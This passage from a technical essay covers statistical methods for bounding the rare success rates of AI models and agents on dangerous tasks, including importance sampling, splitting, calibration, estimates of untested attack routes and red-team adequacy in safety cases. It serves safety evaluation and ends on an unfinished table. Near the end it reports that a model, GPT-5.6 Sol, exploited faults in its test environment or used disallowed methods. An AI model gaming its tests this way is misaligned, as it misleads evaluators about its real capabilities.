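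The same method, due to Clopper and Pearson, also works when some runs succeed. The 95% upper bound is about 4.7/*n* with one success, 6.3/*n* with two, and 10.5/*n* with five. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version, which also gives a lower bound and divides the allowed error between the two bounds. With no successes, the upper end of a 95% two-sided interval is about 3.7/*n*, so evaluators should state which version they used.

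Nazeri and colleagues also compute a lower bound that holds with certainty. They search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Every output they find raises the bound, and a poor search leaves the bound valid but lower than necessary. To get an equally certain upper bound this way, an evaluator would have to list *harmless* outputs until their total probability exceeded 1 − *L*. For a limit *L* of 1 in 100,000, that total would have to exceed 99.999%.

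By the rule of three, an ordinary number of runs with no successes can establish little about rare events. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. One of the models, Olmo-3-7B, never gave a harmful answer to 82% of the questions. For each of those questions, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. For 95% confidence that the bounds for all 313 questions hold at once, the bound for each of those questions rises to about 9 in 10,000.

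Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, drawing answers from altered versions of the models. For most questions, their estimates from 1,000 draws agreed well with those from the 10,000 ordinary answers. But where all 10,000 ordinary answers were harmless, the comparison does not show whether an estimate of 1 in a million is accurate or a hundred times too low.

The binomial bound also depends on how the evaluator collected the data. Suppose *p* is 1% and the evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success to get a bound of 1%. A series of 299 attempts has a 5% chance of containing no successes. If the evaluator starts a new series whenever one contains a success, the chance of getting a series without any within ten tries is 40%. The bound is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance and counts every one.

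More attempts at the same task also cannot replace a variety of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the variance of an average success rate has one part due to chance within each task and another due to differences between tasks. More attempts shrink only the first part. If an agent fails 1,000 times at each of 20 tasks, the 95% bound on its average success rate over those tasks is 3 in 20,000. But if the 20 are a random sample from a larger population of tasks, the agent might still be able to do up to 14% of the tasks in that population. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

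### Why weighted successes need a cap

The binomial bound assumes that every attempt counts as either 0 or 1. Under importance sampling, a success counts as its weight, which may be any positive number, so the bound does not apply. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that an unknown mean has no useful confidence interval unless the analyst restricts the possible distributions.

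*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) sets out three conditions on a family of distributions: every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and a mixture of two members is also a member. Under these conditions, a method that gives a finite bound with certainty for even one distribution in the family has zero guaranteed coverage over the whole family. This holds even if the experimenter decides after each observation whether to take another. According to Romano and Wolf, it also holds if the distributions are assumed to have finite variance, or even if all their higher moments are finite.

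The mean in importance sampling is a probability, so 1 is always a valid upper bound. Without a cap on the weights, it is essentially the only upper bound that an evaluator can calculate from the weighted successes. Suppose a formula gives a bound below one half in a tenth of the runs on some model, where each run has 1,000 hinted attempts. Suppose a second model is the same except that it has an additional way of succeeding, with a probability of one half without hints and 1 in a billion with them. Only about one run in a million would contain a success of this kind, so the formula still gives a bound below one half in about a tenth of runs. Those bounds are wrong, because *p* is above one half for the second model. A formula with a 5% error rate must therefore give a bound of at least one half in at least 95% of runs on every model. The same argument works for any other value below 1.

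### What a known cap makes possible

Suppose the evaluator knows that no success has a weight above *W*. A simple device then makes the binomial bound usable again. After each successful attempt, the evaluator flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability *w*(*x*)/*W*, and after each failure they record tails. An attempt drawn from the proposal then gives heads with probability exactly *p*/*W*. The evaluator applies the binomial bound to the number of heads and multiplies it by *W*. If there are no heads in *n* attempts,

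*p* < 3*W*/*n*, with 95% confidence.

In the two-route example, *W* is 0.09. A run of 1,000 attempts without a B success has about 500 A successes. Each has a 1 in 45,000 chance of giving heads, so almost always none of them do, and the bound is 2.7 in 10,000. That is about one-eleventh of the 3 in 1,000 that 1,000 ordinary failures would give, and 270 times the evaluator's estimate of 1 in a million.

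Other methods use the weights directly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a bound that depends on both the variance of the weighted outcomes and the cap. One such bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality, gives about 8 in 10,000 for the same run. The calculated variance of a low run is tiny, so almost all of the bound comes from the cap. Romano and Wolf show that when the range is known, an interval can be valid at every sample size and, for large enough samples, nearly as short as the usual normal interval.

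To show with the cap that *p* is below 5 in a million, an evaluator needs about 54,000 hinted attempts with no heads. The dangerous model passes this test 0.25% of the time, compared with 90.5% when the evaluator compared one estimate with the limit. But the safer model, with a *p* of 2 in a million, passes only 30% of the time. With 300,000 attempts, the evaluator can allow up to nine heads and keep the error rate below 5%. The safer model then passes 86% of the time. Running the same test by plain repetition would take about 3.3 million attempts.

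### Where a cap could come from

The evaluator can't use the largest weight in a run in place of a cap. In a low run, that weight is 2 in a million. With that value as *W*, every A success gives heads and the bound is 1.05 in a million, about a tenth of the true *p*. Cutting off large weights at a chosen value doesn't work either, because it lowers the average of the weighted outcomes as well as limiting their range. An upper bound on that average is then no longer an upper bound on *p*.

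Guaranteeing a cap on the weights requires control over the proposal distribution. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020), which describes a method of searching data for rare classes, sets a minimum probability for choosing each item. This limits the weights, but more of the search goes to unpromising items. Someone evaluating a language model can do something similar by tossing a fair coin before each attempt to decide whether to include the hints, then calculating the weights for the mixture of attempts with and without hints. The mixture produces every outcome at least half as often as the ordinary model does, so no weight can exceed 2.

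A cap of 2 gives a bound of 6/*n*, which is worse than the bound from plain repetition. Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into their proposal, but they do so at each token. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the original model can, though the implied cap is far too high to be useful. With equal shares, the cap doubles with every token and reaches about 10⁶⁰ after 200 tokens.

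The evaluator can improve on plain repetition only with a cap below 1, which no mixture can guarantee. A cap of 0.09 means that the hints make *every* way of succeeding at least eleven times as likely, including ways nobody has thought of. *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments* (2011) has a related condition, since its upper bound holds only if the sampled region contains the whole rare event.

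If the assumed cap is wrong, the bound can fail much more often than its stated confidence implies. Suppose the model can also succeed by a third route, with a probability of 1 in 1,000 both with and without hints. These successes have a weight of 1, but 37% of hinted runs contain none of them. In most of those runs, the evaluator would report a bound of 2.7 in 10,000, which is less than a third of the true *p*. Repeating the run would probably reveal this route, but it would not reveal a route that the shared proposal excludes.

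### A clean record at every milestone

Milestone tests need no importance weights, but a bound on the whole task depends on assumptions about how the steps combine. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated such bounds for campaigns of repeated attempts. From forty failures at "Implement paper", ten at each milestone, they calculated how many attempts an agent could make with at most a 1% chance of completing the task, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure erases all progress and 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

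The calculation considers every combination of the four success rates that would give forty failures at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. The product of the rates is largest when all four are equal, at about 8.8% each. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In a campaign of *B* attempts, such a series can end at *B* − 3 different points, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This bound stays below 1% up to *B* = 169. A computer-assisted proof that accounts for the attempts used up in partial series raises the limit to 185 attempts, the highest this method can certify.

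If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign. At a success rate of 8.8%, its chance of getting them is just under 1% in ten attempts and over 1% in eleven.

Further tests help much more in the first case than in the second. The limits for full reset in this table come from the simple formula:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts certified if failure erases all progress | Attempts certified if the agent keeps its progress |
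|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

A developer who doesn't know whether an attacker could save their progress should use the last column. A saved file, a working password or a foothold on a server may survive a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also analyse tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only part of the progress. The limits for these tasks lie between those for losing all progress and those for losing none.

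The certificate depends on these assumptions:

- The agent must pass every milestone in order, without skipping any or finishing by another route.
- A failure erases all the progress that the calculation assumes it does.
- Every try at a milestone counts towards the total number of attempts.
- Whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate from the prepared state.
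- The evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance, and the test results at each milestone are independent, with a constant success rate.

In the agent tasks described earlier, about one successful run in five violated the first assumption. The fourth assumption must hold after every possible history, not just on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues illustrate this with attempts that share a cause. If a task has two milestones and the agent passes both in 5% of campaigns and neither in the rest, tests in fresh campaigns show a 5% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.25%, but the agent completes the task in 5% of campaigns.

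Nearly all of the bound's strength comes from the fourth assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo that holds however successes at different milestones depend on each other. Applied to the forty failures, it limits the chance of completing one full trial to about 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 16,600. Forty failures at the whole task would give roughly the same bound, which is too weak to certify even one full trial at the 1% level.

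### What to report

A reader can judge a rare-event estimate only if the evaluator reports how many runs they made, what each one gave, how they pooled them, and what the upper bound assumes. For ten hinted runs without a B success or any heads, the report could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | Ten runs of 1,000 hinted attempts, a number fixed in advance, with none left out |
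| Estimates | All ten, ranging from 0.95 to 1.05 in a million |
| Pooling rule | The mean, chosen in advance: 1.00 in a million |
| Largest weight | 0.000002, or 0.02% of the successes' total weight |
| Upper bound | 27 in a million, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | Attempts are independent, and the hints make every way of succeeding at least eleven times as likely |

The largest weight and the assumed cap together show how fragile the estimate is. One more success with a weight of 0.09 would raise the mean tenfold, from 1 to 10 in a million. If the evaluator had reported only the mean and its calculated error, the result would have been 1.00 ± 0.01 in a million.

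The developer cannot claim that *p* is below a limit of 5 in a million, even though all ten estimates are about a fifth of that limit. If the evaluator can't defend the cap, they should state that the hinted runs give no useful upper bound, and report the bound from any ordinary attempts they have made.

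## Testing whether the sampling method misses ways of succeeding

If an evaluator repeats a run thirty times with the same hints, all thirty runs will miss any way of succeeding that the hints rule out. To find out whether the hints rule any out, the evaluator has to vary the method or check it against evidence other than its own results.

### Two channels and three measures of progress

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, studied variations on a form of splitting that doesn't fix its levels in advance. The program simulates 100 random paths and ranks them by the highest level each reached on some measure of progress. It deletes the lowest path, copies one of the others up to the point where it passed the deleted path's highest level, and continues the copy with new random numbers. Each deletion multiplies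 the estimate by 99/100, so an event with a probability of 1 in 10 billion takes about 2,300 deletions. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased whatever measure of progress the program uses.

In the main test, a particle under random forces moves over a landscape with two deep basins joined by an upper and a lower channel. The test estimates how often the particle reaches the second basin before falling back into the first. It measures progress by distance from the first basin, closeness to the second, and horizontal position. The table shows two of these measures in one setting, with six million runs for each. Estimates are in units of 1 in 100 billion, and the shares exclude runs that returned zero.

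| Measure of progress | Runs that found only the upper channel | Their average estimate | Runs that found only the lower channel | Their average estimate | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first basin | 51% | 15 | 48% | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Horizontal position | 0.04% | 14,000 | 99% | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The averages of all runs agree well, as the proof requires. But the upper channel carries about three quarters of the probability, and when the method uses horizontal position, 99% of the runs miss that channel, as in the two-route example. Those runs give estimates that average less than a third of the true value. Thirty runs using horizontal position have about a 1% chance of including one that found only the upper channel.

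A path that heads for the upper channel moves away from the first basin early, so it scores well on distance. But it gains little in horizontal position, and the program usually deletes it before it gets far.

With too few runs, the confidence intervals for the different measures did not overlap. Specialists in splitting call this "apparent bias", and an evaluator who saw it might wrongly conclude that the program was faulty. With enough runs the intervals did overlap, but rarer crossings needed more runs, and in the rarest case six million runs per measure were not enough.

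Bréhier and colleagues therefore advise using several measures of progress and adding independent runs at least until the intervals overlap. They also recommend varying the number of paths and the number deleted at each step, since neither should affect the average.

Overlap between estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, as their own data show. Without the highest 1,000 of the six million estimates for each measure, the average is 0.9 for closeness to the second basin and 1.0 for horizontal position, in the table's units. A hundred runs with either measure would have about a 98% chance of including none of those top 1,000. An evaluator who compared only these two measures would therefore probably have found them agreeing on a value six or seven times too low. Both measures reward movement towards the target, and only the distance from the starting basin revealed the problem.

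A better measure would avoid the difficulty but is hard to find. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, Rolland and Simonnet (2014) found that poor measures could make the variance much larger than theory predicted and produce a bias of unexpected size and sign, even in systems with only two variables. These effects disappeared when they used the ideal measure, which is the probability of success from each position. For an agent, that would be its chance of completing the task from its current state, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate.

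### Varying the hints, milestones and experts

For a language model, the simplest way to vary the sampling method is to use a second set of hints. Suppose the evaluator in the two-route example also writes hints about stolen passwords, and that with these hints the model succeeds by route B in half of its attempts and by route A once in 10,000. A run of 1,000 attempts then usually gives an estimate of 9.0 ± 0.3 in a million, whereas the run with web-server hints usually gave 1.00 ± 0.03 in a million. These intervals are far apart, so at least one run must have missed a way of succeeding.

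Both estimates leave out a way of succeeding, so the true value of 10 in a million is higher than either. Averaging them would give 5 in a million, and choosing the higher one would still leave out route A. Adding runs until the intervals overlap would work, but could take tens of thousands of attempts or more.

The evaluator can improve the estimate by treating the 2,000 attempts as one sample from a mixture of the two proposals. Each success is weighted by its probability without hints, divided by the *average* of its probabilities under the two sets of hints. A success by route B has a weight of 0.000036 instead of 0.09, because the password hints make it common. The combined estimate is about 10.0 ± 0.3 in a million. Even 900,000 attempts with the web-server hints alone would have given a standard error three times as large.

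Other parts of an agent evaluation allow similar variations, with some complications:

- **Milestones.** One list might reward access to the web server, and another the number of working passwords collected. If the two products differ by more than chance allows, at least one list excludes successes or starts its runs from unrepresentative states. A success that fits neither list lowers both products, which may then agree.
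- **Scaffolds.** A different scaffold may lead the agent to try different things, but it also changes *p*, because the scaffold is one of the conditions of the claim. Two estimates can therefore differ without either being wrong. The evaluator can still use the second scaffold to search for routes, then write hints for them in the original one.
- **Experts.** Where an expert picks from the model's completions, a second expert may continue with a line of attack that the first rejected. The formula for scoring help is only a convention, so two experts who agree on a number have not confirmed the success rate. What matters more is whether they succeeded in the same way.

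It helps to record the route of each success and compare estimates route by route, as Bréhier and colleagues did for the two channels. Two estimates can have similar totals even though one is too low for route A and the other is too low for route B. Bréhier and colleagues also suggest that, with a good measure of progress, the mix of channels among paths that reach a given level should not depend much on the level. If runs that collect passwords make up half of those passing the first milestone and almost none of those passing the third, the evaluator should check whether the milestones are filtering them out.

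These variations cannot reveal a route that every version misses. Suppose the model could also succeed by phoning the company's help desk, but neither set of hints ever leads it to do so. The combined estimate would still be 10.0 ± 0.3 in a million, however much the help-desk route adds to *p*. Five sets of hints by one author are weaker evidence than five by people who worked separately, and a model that suggests its own hints may leave out the same things each time.

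### Calibration on easier tasks

A second test applies the method to tasks that the model completes often enough for its success rate to be measured by repeated runs. Højmark and colleagues did this with ten agent tasks, which exposed faults in the milestone method that its error bars did not show.

The comparison needs a fair number of plain successes. Suppose the method estimates a success rate of 5 in 10,000 for a task whose true rate is 10 in 10,000. In 10,000 plain attempts, the evaluator can expect ten successes instead of the five the estimate predicts. If the estimate were right, ten or more would still occur about 3% of the time, so 10,000 attempts are barely enough to detect an error of a factor of two. Testing several tasks gives clearer evidence. If a method were equally likely to err in either direction, ten independent estimates would all be too low only about once in a thousand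 times.

When a method fails on easy tasks, there is little reason to trust it on hard ones. Success on easy tasks is harder to interpret, because the error may grow as successes become rarer. Bréhier and colleagues give a striking example. They deliberately programmed their splitting method incorrectly in two ways, both of which mishandled paths that tied for the lowest place. They then estimated how often a randomly moving particle makes headway against a steady drift:

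| Program | Easier event | Much rarer event |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.6 in 10,000 | 120 in a trillion |
| First faulty version | 1.7 in 10,000 (2.1 times too low) | 1.4 in a trillion (86 times too low) |
| Second faulty version | 3.3 in 10,000 (10% too low) | 61 in a trillion (50% too low) |

These are averages over six million runs, so the shortfalls are bias, not skew. For the less rare event, 600 million direct simulations confirmed the correct program's answer. This check was not possible for the rarer event, whose reference value comes from the correct program itself.

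An evaluator who measures the error on easy tasks and extrapolates may underestimate the error on harder ones, as would have happened with both faulty versions. The logarithm of the rarer event's probability is 2.9 times that of the easier event's probability. If the logarithm of the error grew in proportion, the first version's estimate for the rarer event would be about 8 times too low, but it was 86 times too low. The second version's estimate would be 25% too low, but it was 50% too low. Calibrating at several levels of difficulty would show whether the error is growing, but not how fast it grows beyond the hardest level that plain repetition can measure.

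Easy tasks may also have fewer routes to success than hard ones. In another experiment, Bréhier and colleagues used a landscape with a single pass between the basins. Estimates based on four measures of progress agreed with each other and with direct simulation, down to a probability of about 1.6 in 100,000. When they reshaped the landscape to have two passes, the estimates based on horizontal position fluctuated far more than the others. The estimated probability was roughly the same as in a comparable case with one pass, so they attribute the fluctuations to the second pathway rather than to the rarity of the event. Calibrating only on the first landscape would not have revealed this problem.

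Calibration tasks should therefore resemble the dangerous task in the number and variety of possible solutions, as well as in subject. Evaluators can create such tasks by making the real one easier, for example by giving the agent more time or a less well defended target. But a weakened target may have an easy route that the real target lacks, and nearly all the successes may come from it. The calibration would then test how well the method measures success by that route.

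### Diagnostics that do not rest on the sample variance

The calculated standard error is a poor warning sign. The check by Chatterjee and Diaconis, which uses the largest weight's share of the total, is a better one once a run contains a B success. If the run has no B success, neither gives a warning.

A similar diagnostic for splitting methods without weights is to count how many original paths have surviving descendants. In one run, Bréhier and colleagues found that all 20 final paths descended from two original paths. An evaluator who uses milestones can trace each success back to the runs that passed the first milestone, and treat the result as fragile if only a few of those runs have successful descendants. Finding many ancestors is less informative, because they may all have taken the same route.

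Such diagnostics are limited by the records they use. A second model could be identical to the one in the two-route example except that it has no route B. In 1,000 attempts with the web-server hints, the two models produce different kinds of records only if the first succeeds at least once by route B, which has a 9.5% chance of happening. Any diagnostic that uses only those records can therefore flag the first model at most 9.5 percentage points more often than the second.

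Choi and Glynn propose a measure, *logarithmic relative accuracy*, that does reflect unexplored regions. They consider a series of problems of growing size *n*, in which the event becomes exponentially rarer and the number of draws grows as e^(*rn*). If the relative error |*p̂*/*p* − 1| shrinks roughly as e^(−*δn*), the logarithmic relative accuracy is *δ*. For an efficient proposal, *δ* is always *r*/2, so a hundred times as many draws reduce the error tenfold. As *r* increases in their random walk with two exits, *δ* levels off until some draws reach the second exit.

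An evaluator cannot compute the measure from a run because its definition contains the true *p*. The definition also applies to a series of problems, whereas a dangerous task is a single problem. The measure is mainly useful in theory, for determining which of two proposals is better at a given sample size. In the random walk, a proposal aimed at the more likely exit does better than plain sampling up to a certain number of draws. Beyond that number it does worse, because plain sampling reaches the other exit in fewer draws.

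The same idea is practical in calibration, where the evaluator can measure the true rate by plain repetition. The evaluator can increase the number of hinted attempts and plot the estimate's actual error against that number. In the two-route example, as attempts increased from 100 to 1,000, the typical error would stay at about 90%, while the standard error calculated from the A successes would fall from 10% to 3%. That gap would show that the hints miss something on the calibration task, but not whether they miss anything on the real task.

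### Mixing in the model's own distribution

Hints that rule out a way of succeeding bias the estimator. A *defensive mixture* of hinted and plain attempts, like the coin-toss scheme described earlier, removes this bias. If a share *a* of the attempts are plain, no weight can exceed 1/*a*.

This makes the estimate right on average, but it may hardly change the result of a typical run. Suppose the web-server hints rule out route B completely and the evaluator makes half of 1,000 attempts without them. The chance that any of those 500 attempts succeeds by route B is 0.45%. If one does, its weight is 2, and it raises the estimate by 2,000 in a million, or 200 times the true *p*. The other 99.5% of runs still give about 1 in a million, so the mixture no longer excludes route B, but its estimates are extremely skewed.

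The evaluator can therefore guarantee no more about an unforeseen route than *a* × *n* plain attempts would support. If no success of a certain kind occurs in *n* attempts, the rule of three limits its probability to 3/(*an*), with 95% confidence. If one tenth of 1,000 attempts are made without hints, the limit is 3%. To lower it to 5 in a million, the evaluator would need six million attempts, 600,000 of them without hints, whereas 600,000 attempts would be enough if all of them were made without hints.

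Choi and Glynn reach a similar conclusion for large samples. On their logarithmic scale, a mixture is as accurate as its best component at each sample size, so plain sampling contributes only when the sample is large enough to make plain sampling the best component. They also warn that mixing has a drawback. In a half-and-half mixture, the plain draws almost never produce the rare event, and the successes that do occur have weights about twice as large as they would without the plain draws.

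A smaller share of plain attempts reduces precision only modestly. If a tenth of the attempts in the two-route example are plain, the standard error of the route A estimate rises by about 11%. That increase is acceptable for an unbiased estimator, as long as nobody treats the lack of bias as evidence that the hints cover every route. If the evaluator can think of another route, attempts with hints aimed at that route are far more useful than the same number of plain attempts.

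### Bounding the successes from outside

All these tests look for successes that the method missed. Another approach is to show where success is impossible, then estimate the probability of everything else. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how standard methods can underestimate risk without any sign that the estimate is wrong, and develops a method of this kind for systems like self-driving cars.

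They prove that this can happen when importance sampling covers only one of two regions. For example, suppose a quantity has a standard normal distribution and a crash occurs if it is above 4 or below −3.6. The total probability of a crash is 191 in a million, of which 159 come from the lower region. With a proposal distribution centred on 4, a run of 1,000 draws gives an estimate of about 32 in a million, with a calculated standard error of about 7%. The evaluator would need nearly 70 trillion draws to expect one from the lower region.

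Engineers often have a program choose the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a milder version of the event, fits a proposal to the successes it finds, and repeats this for progressively harder versions. If the fitted proposal is too simple, it may cover only one of the regions where successes occur. Arief and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional problem with two important regions and probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, while usually reporting a relative error below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but an evaluator would not normally know that two were needed.

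Their upper bound assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if some conditions cause a crash, any conditions at least as extreme in every respect also cause one. For example, suppose we describe a car's braking by its strength and duration. If the car behind avoids a crash when the first car brakes at 6 metres per second squared for three seconds, the assumption implies that it also avoids one whenever the braking is both gentler and shorter, so a single simulation rules out crashes across a whole rectangle of conditions.

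The method has two stages:

1. The evaluator runs simulations, using any sampling method, and marks the rectangle that each safe one clears. Every possible crash must then lie outside all the rectangles. A neural network learns a smoother boundary for this outside region, and the evaluator adjusts it until everything the network treats as safe lies within the cleared rectangles.
2. The evaluator estimates the probability of the outside region by importance sampling. Since the boundary is now known, an optimisation program can find every part of the region that needs its own component in the proposal.

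The outside region includes all the crashes and some safe conditions, so its probability is at least *p*. The final estimate can still fall below *p* by chance, but enough draws will keep the probability of it falling short by more than a chosen margin within a chosen error rate. A poor first stage or a weak network makes the bound looser but not invalid. In the two-dimensional problem, the upper bounds were still above the true values even though the first stage used the samples from the faulty cross-entropy run.

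Arief and colleagues also tested a simulated automated car that follows a human driver, whose behaviour depends on 15 random accelerations over a minute. Checking whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, while plain repetition would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. However, nobody knew the true probability, and Arief and colleagues describe this system only as close to monotone. If very hard braking triggered an emergency stop but moderate braking did not, a simulation in which hard braking was safe would lead the method to count moderate braking as safe even when it causes a crash.

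*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, extends the guarantee from normal distributions to many others without heavy tails. The system can be a black box, but the evaluator must know the distribution of its random inputs and be able to change it. The upper bound still requires monotonicity.

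### Could an agent's successes be bounded in this way?

A language-model agent meets the first of these requirements quite well. Its randomness comes mainly from choosing tokens, and the evaluator knows the probability of each choice and can change it with hints. But monotonicity has no obvious meaning for texts, because no command is "more extreme" than another in a way that guarantees it succeeds whenever the other does. A failed attempt therefore rules out only the exact text the agent wrote, which usually has a tiny probability.

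An agent's success rate may be closer to monotonic in the conditions of a test. An agent with four hours can usually do at least as well as one with two, and a target with more security flaws is usually easier to attack. Suppose only one target in 100,000 has ten or more flaws, and the agent's success rate never falls as the number of flaws rises. Its success rate on a random target is then at most its success rate on targets with nine flaws, plus 1 in 100,000.

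The second term makes the bound too loose to be useful. In the driving problem, the same conditions always produce the same result, so one safe simulation shows that those conditions are safe. An agent, however, may fail against a target on one attempt and succeed on the next. After 3,000 failures against targets with nine flaws, the evaluator can say only that the agent's success rate against such targets is below 1 in 1,000, and the bound for a random target is hardly any lower. Getting it near 1 in 100,000 would take hundreds of thousands of failures, about as many as plain repetition needs.

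Even this weak form of monotonicity can fail. An additional flaw may lead the agent into a dead end, and the human-written starting states in the trials by Højmark and colleagues sometimes made agents do worse. For systems that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest that a neural network might learn to redescribe the inputs so that monotonicity holds. To use this for an agent, an evaluator would have to show that the new description places every possible success outside the cleared region, including successes that no test has produced.

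## Strategies nobody has tried, and what a safety case may say about them

An evaluator can vary the hints, milestones and experts only for strategies that somebody has thought of, so every version of the test may miss a route like phoning the help desk. A safety case has to address such strategies because people may find them after release.

### Tested and untested routes

Let *t* be the probability that one attempt succeeds by a route the evaluation covered, and *u* the probability that it succeeds by any other route. Then

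*p* = *t* + *u*.

A bound on *t* does not limit *u*. Suppose two models both have a *t* of 2 in a million, but *u* is zero for the first and 1 in 1,000 for the second, which sometimes succeeds by a route that the hinted model never takes. The hinted attempts produce the same records with the same probabilities for both models, so any formula applied to those records gives both the same bound, perhaps 2.1 in a million. That bound is correct for *t* in both models, but the second model's *p* is about 500 times higher. Over 1,000 attempts, the first model has a 0.2% chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 63% chance.

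Attempts without hints do limit *u*, because the model can then take any route it would take by itself. If all 3,000 such attempts fail, *p* as a whole is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But this bound holds only under the test conditions. A user with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a better prompt may get the model to succeed in ways it never would in the test.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

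The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of all the types that don't appear in a sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If *n* observations include *N*₁ types that occurred exactly once, the estimate is *N*₁/*n*.

The method needs successes, so suppose an evaluator collects 50 of them on an easier version of the dangerous task and sorts them by route:

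| Route | Successes |
|---|---|
| Web server | 30 |
| Stolen password | 12 |
| Forgotten backup | 4 |
| Four other routes | 1 each |

Four routes occurred once, so the next success has about a 4/50, or 8%, chance of using a route that isn't in the table. If we set aside each of the 50 successes in turn, four use a route that doesn't appear among the other 49, and the next success should use a new route about as often. If the 50 successes took 250 attempts, about 4/250, or 1.6%, of attempts at the easier task succeed by a new route.

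An estimate based on four cases is rough. To get an upper bound, the evaluator can freeze the list of routes and collect 100 new successes. If all of them use routes on the list, the rule of three limits the share of successes that use unlisted routes to 3%, with 95% confidence. The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what counts as one route. The estimate is close to 100% if every distinct series of commands counts, because almost every success is then unique, but it may be zero if "getting in over the network" is a single route.

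The greater limitation is that the estimate applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. A run of 1,000 attempts with web-server hints usually contains about 500 successes by route A and none by route B. No route occurs exactly once in such a run, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That is nearly right for the model with hints, which uses route B in only 0.02% of its successes, but without the hints the same model uses route B in 90% of its successes.

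A user's tools can change the distribution in the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one automated evaluation relative to the standard scaffold, but that a change of prompt raised its score on a coding benchmark only from 80.8% to 81.4%. The evaluator can't know in advance which changes will matter, and can't find out from a sample drawn with the standard scaffold.

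### Is the red team as good as the users?

One premise of Clymer and colleagues' inability argument is meant to cover *u*. It requires the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with users and with the AI system itself at finding dangerous strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will inevitably miss some. To show that the premise holds for human attackers, they say, a developer must first identify who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Anthropic concedes in the Opus 4.6 card that it has limited understanding of the actors who might seek biological and similar weapons, partly because it lacks access to restricted information.

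The time spent searching matters as well as the searchers' skill. Suppose twenty red-teamers each search for 160 hours, a total of 3,200 hours, and find no dangerous strategy. If people find strategies at a constant rate, the rule of three puts that rate below 3 per 3,200 hours, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, equally skilled users would have a 5% chance of finding a strategy within about 55 combined hours of searching and a 95% chance within 3,200. A popular model gets far more than 3,200 hours of use every day, although few of its users are looking for ways to do harm. The premise therefore requires the red team to be much better at finding strategies, per hour of searching, than the people who will look later.

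Red teams have some advantages, since they can test versions of a model without safeguards and read reasoning that users never see. But developers do not always carry out a full search. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants, because it judged that an earlier model was at least as capable. Anthropic also says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with long experience of language models.

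Users can try methods invented after the test. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This greatly increased what existing models could do. They suggest that a developer either show that the model is so far from dangerous that better scaffolds are unlikely to close the gap, or monitor progress in scaffolding and withdraw the model if necessary. Withdrawal works only if nobody else has a copy of the model. The AI system might also devise its own strategies, and Clymer and colleagues suggest testing its planning ability to argue that this is unlikely.

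The premise is easier to check if evaluators commit to a prediction, as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed in its guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities. The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to do much better, and somebody later compares the predicted performance with what users achieved. METR had not yet fully evaluated a model under these guidelines and called them informed guesses, but the proposal would give evaluators a track record. If second teams had tried thirty times without finding a large improvement, evaluators could be 95% confident that second teams would find one in fewer than about 10% of evaluations of the same kind.

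### Whether unforeseen solutions count

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a success that breaks the rules of the test. METR (2026) met this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software. The result depends mainly on how those attempts are scored:

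| Treatment of disallowed solutions | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
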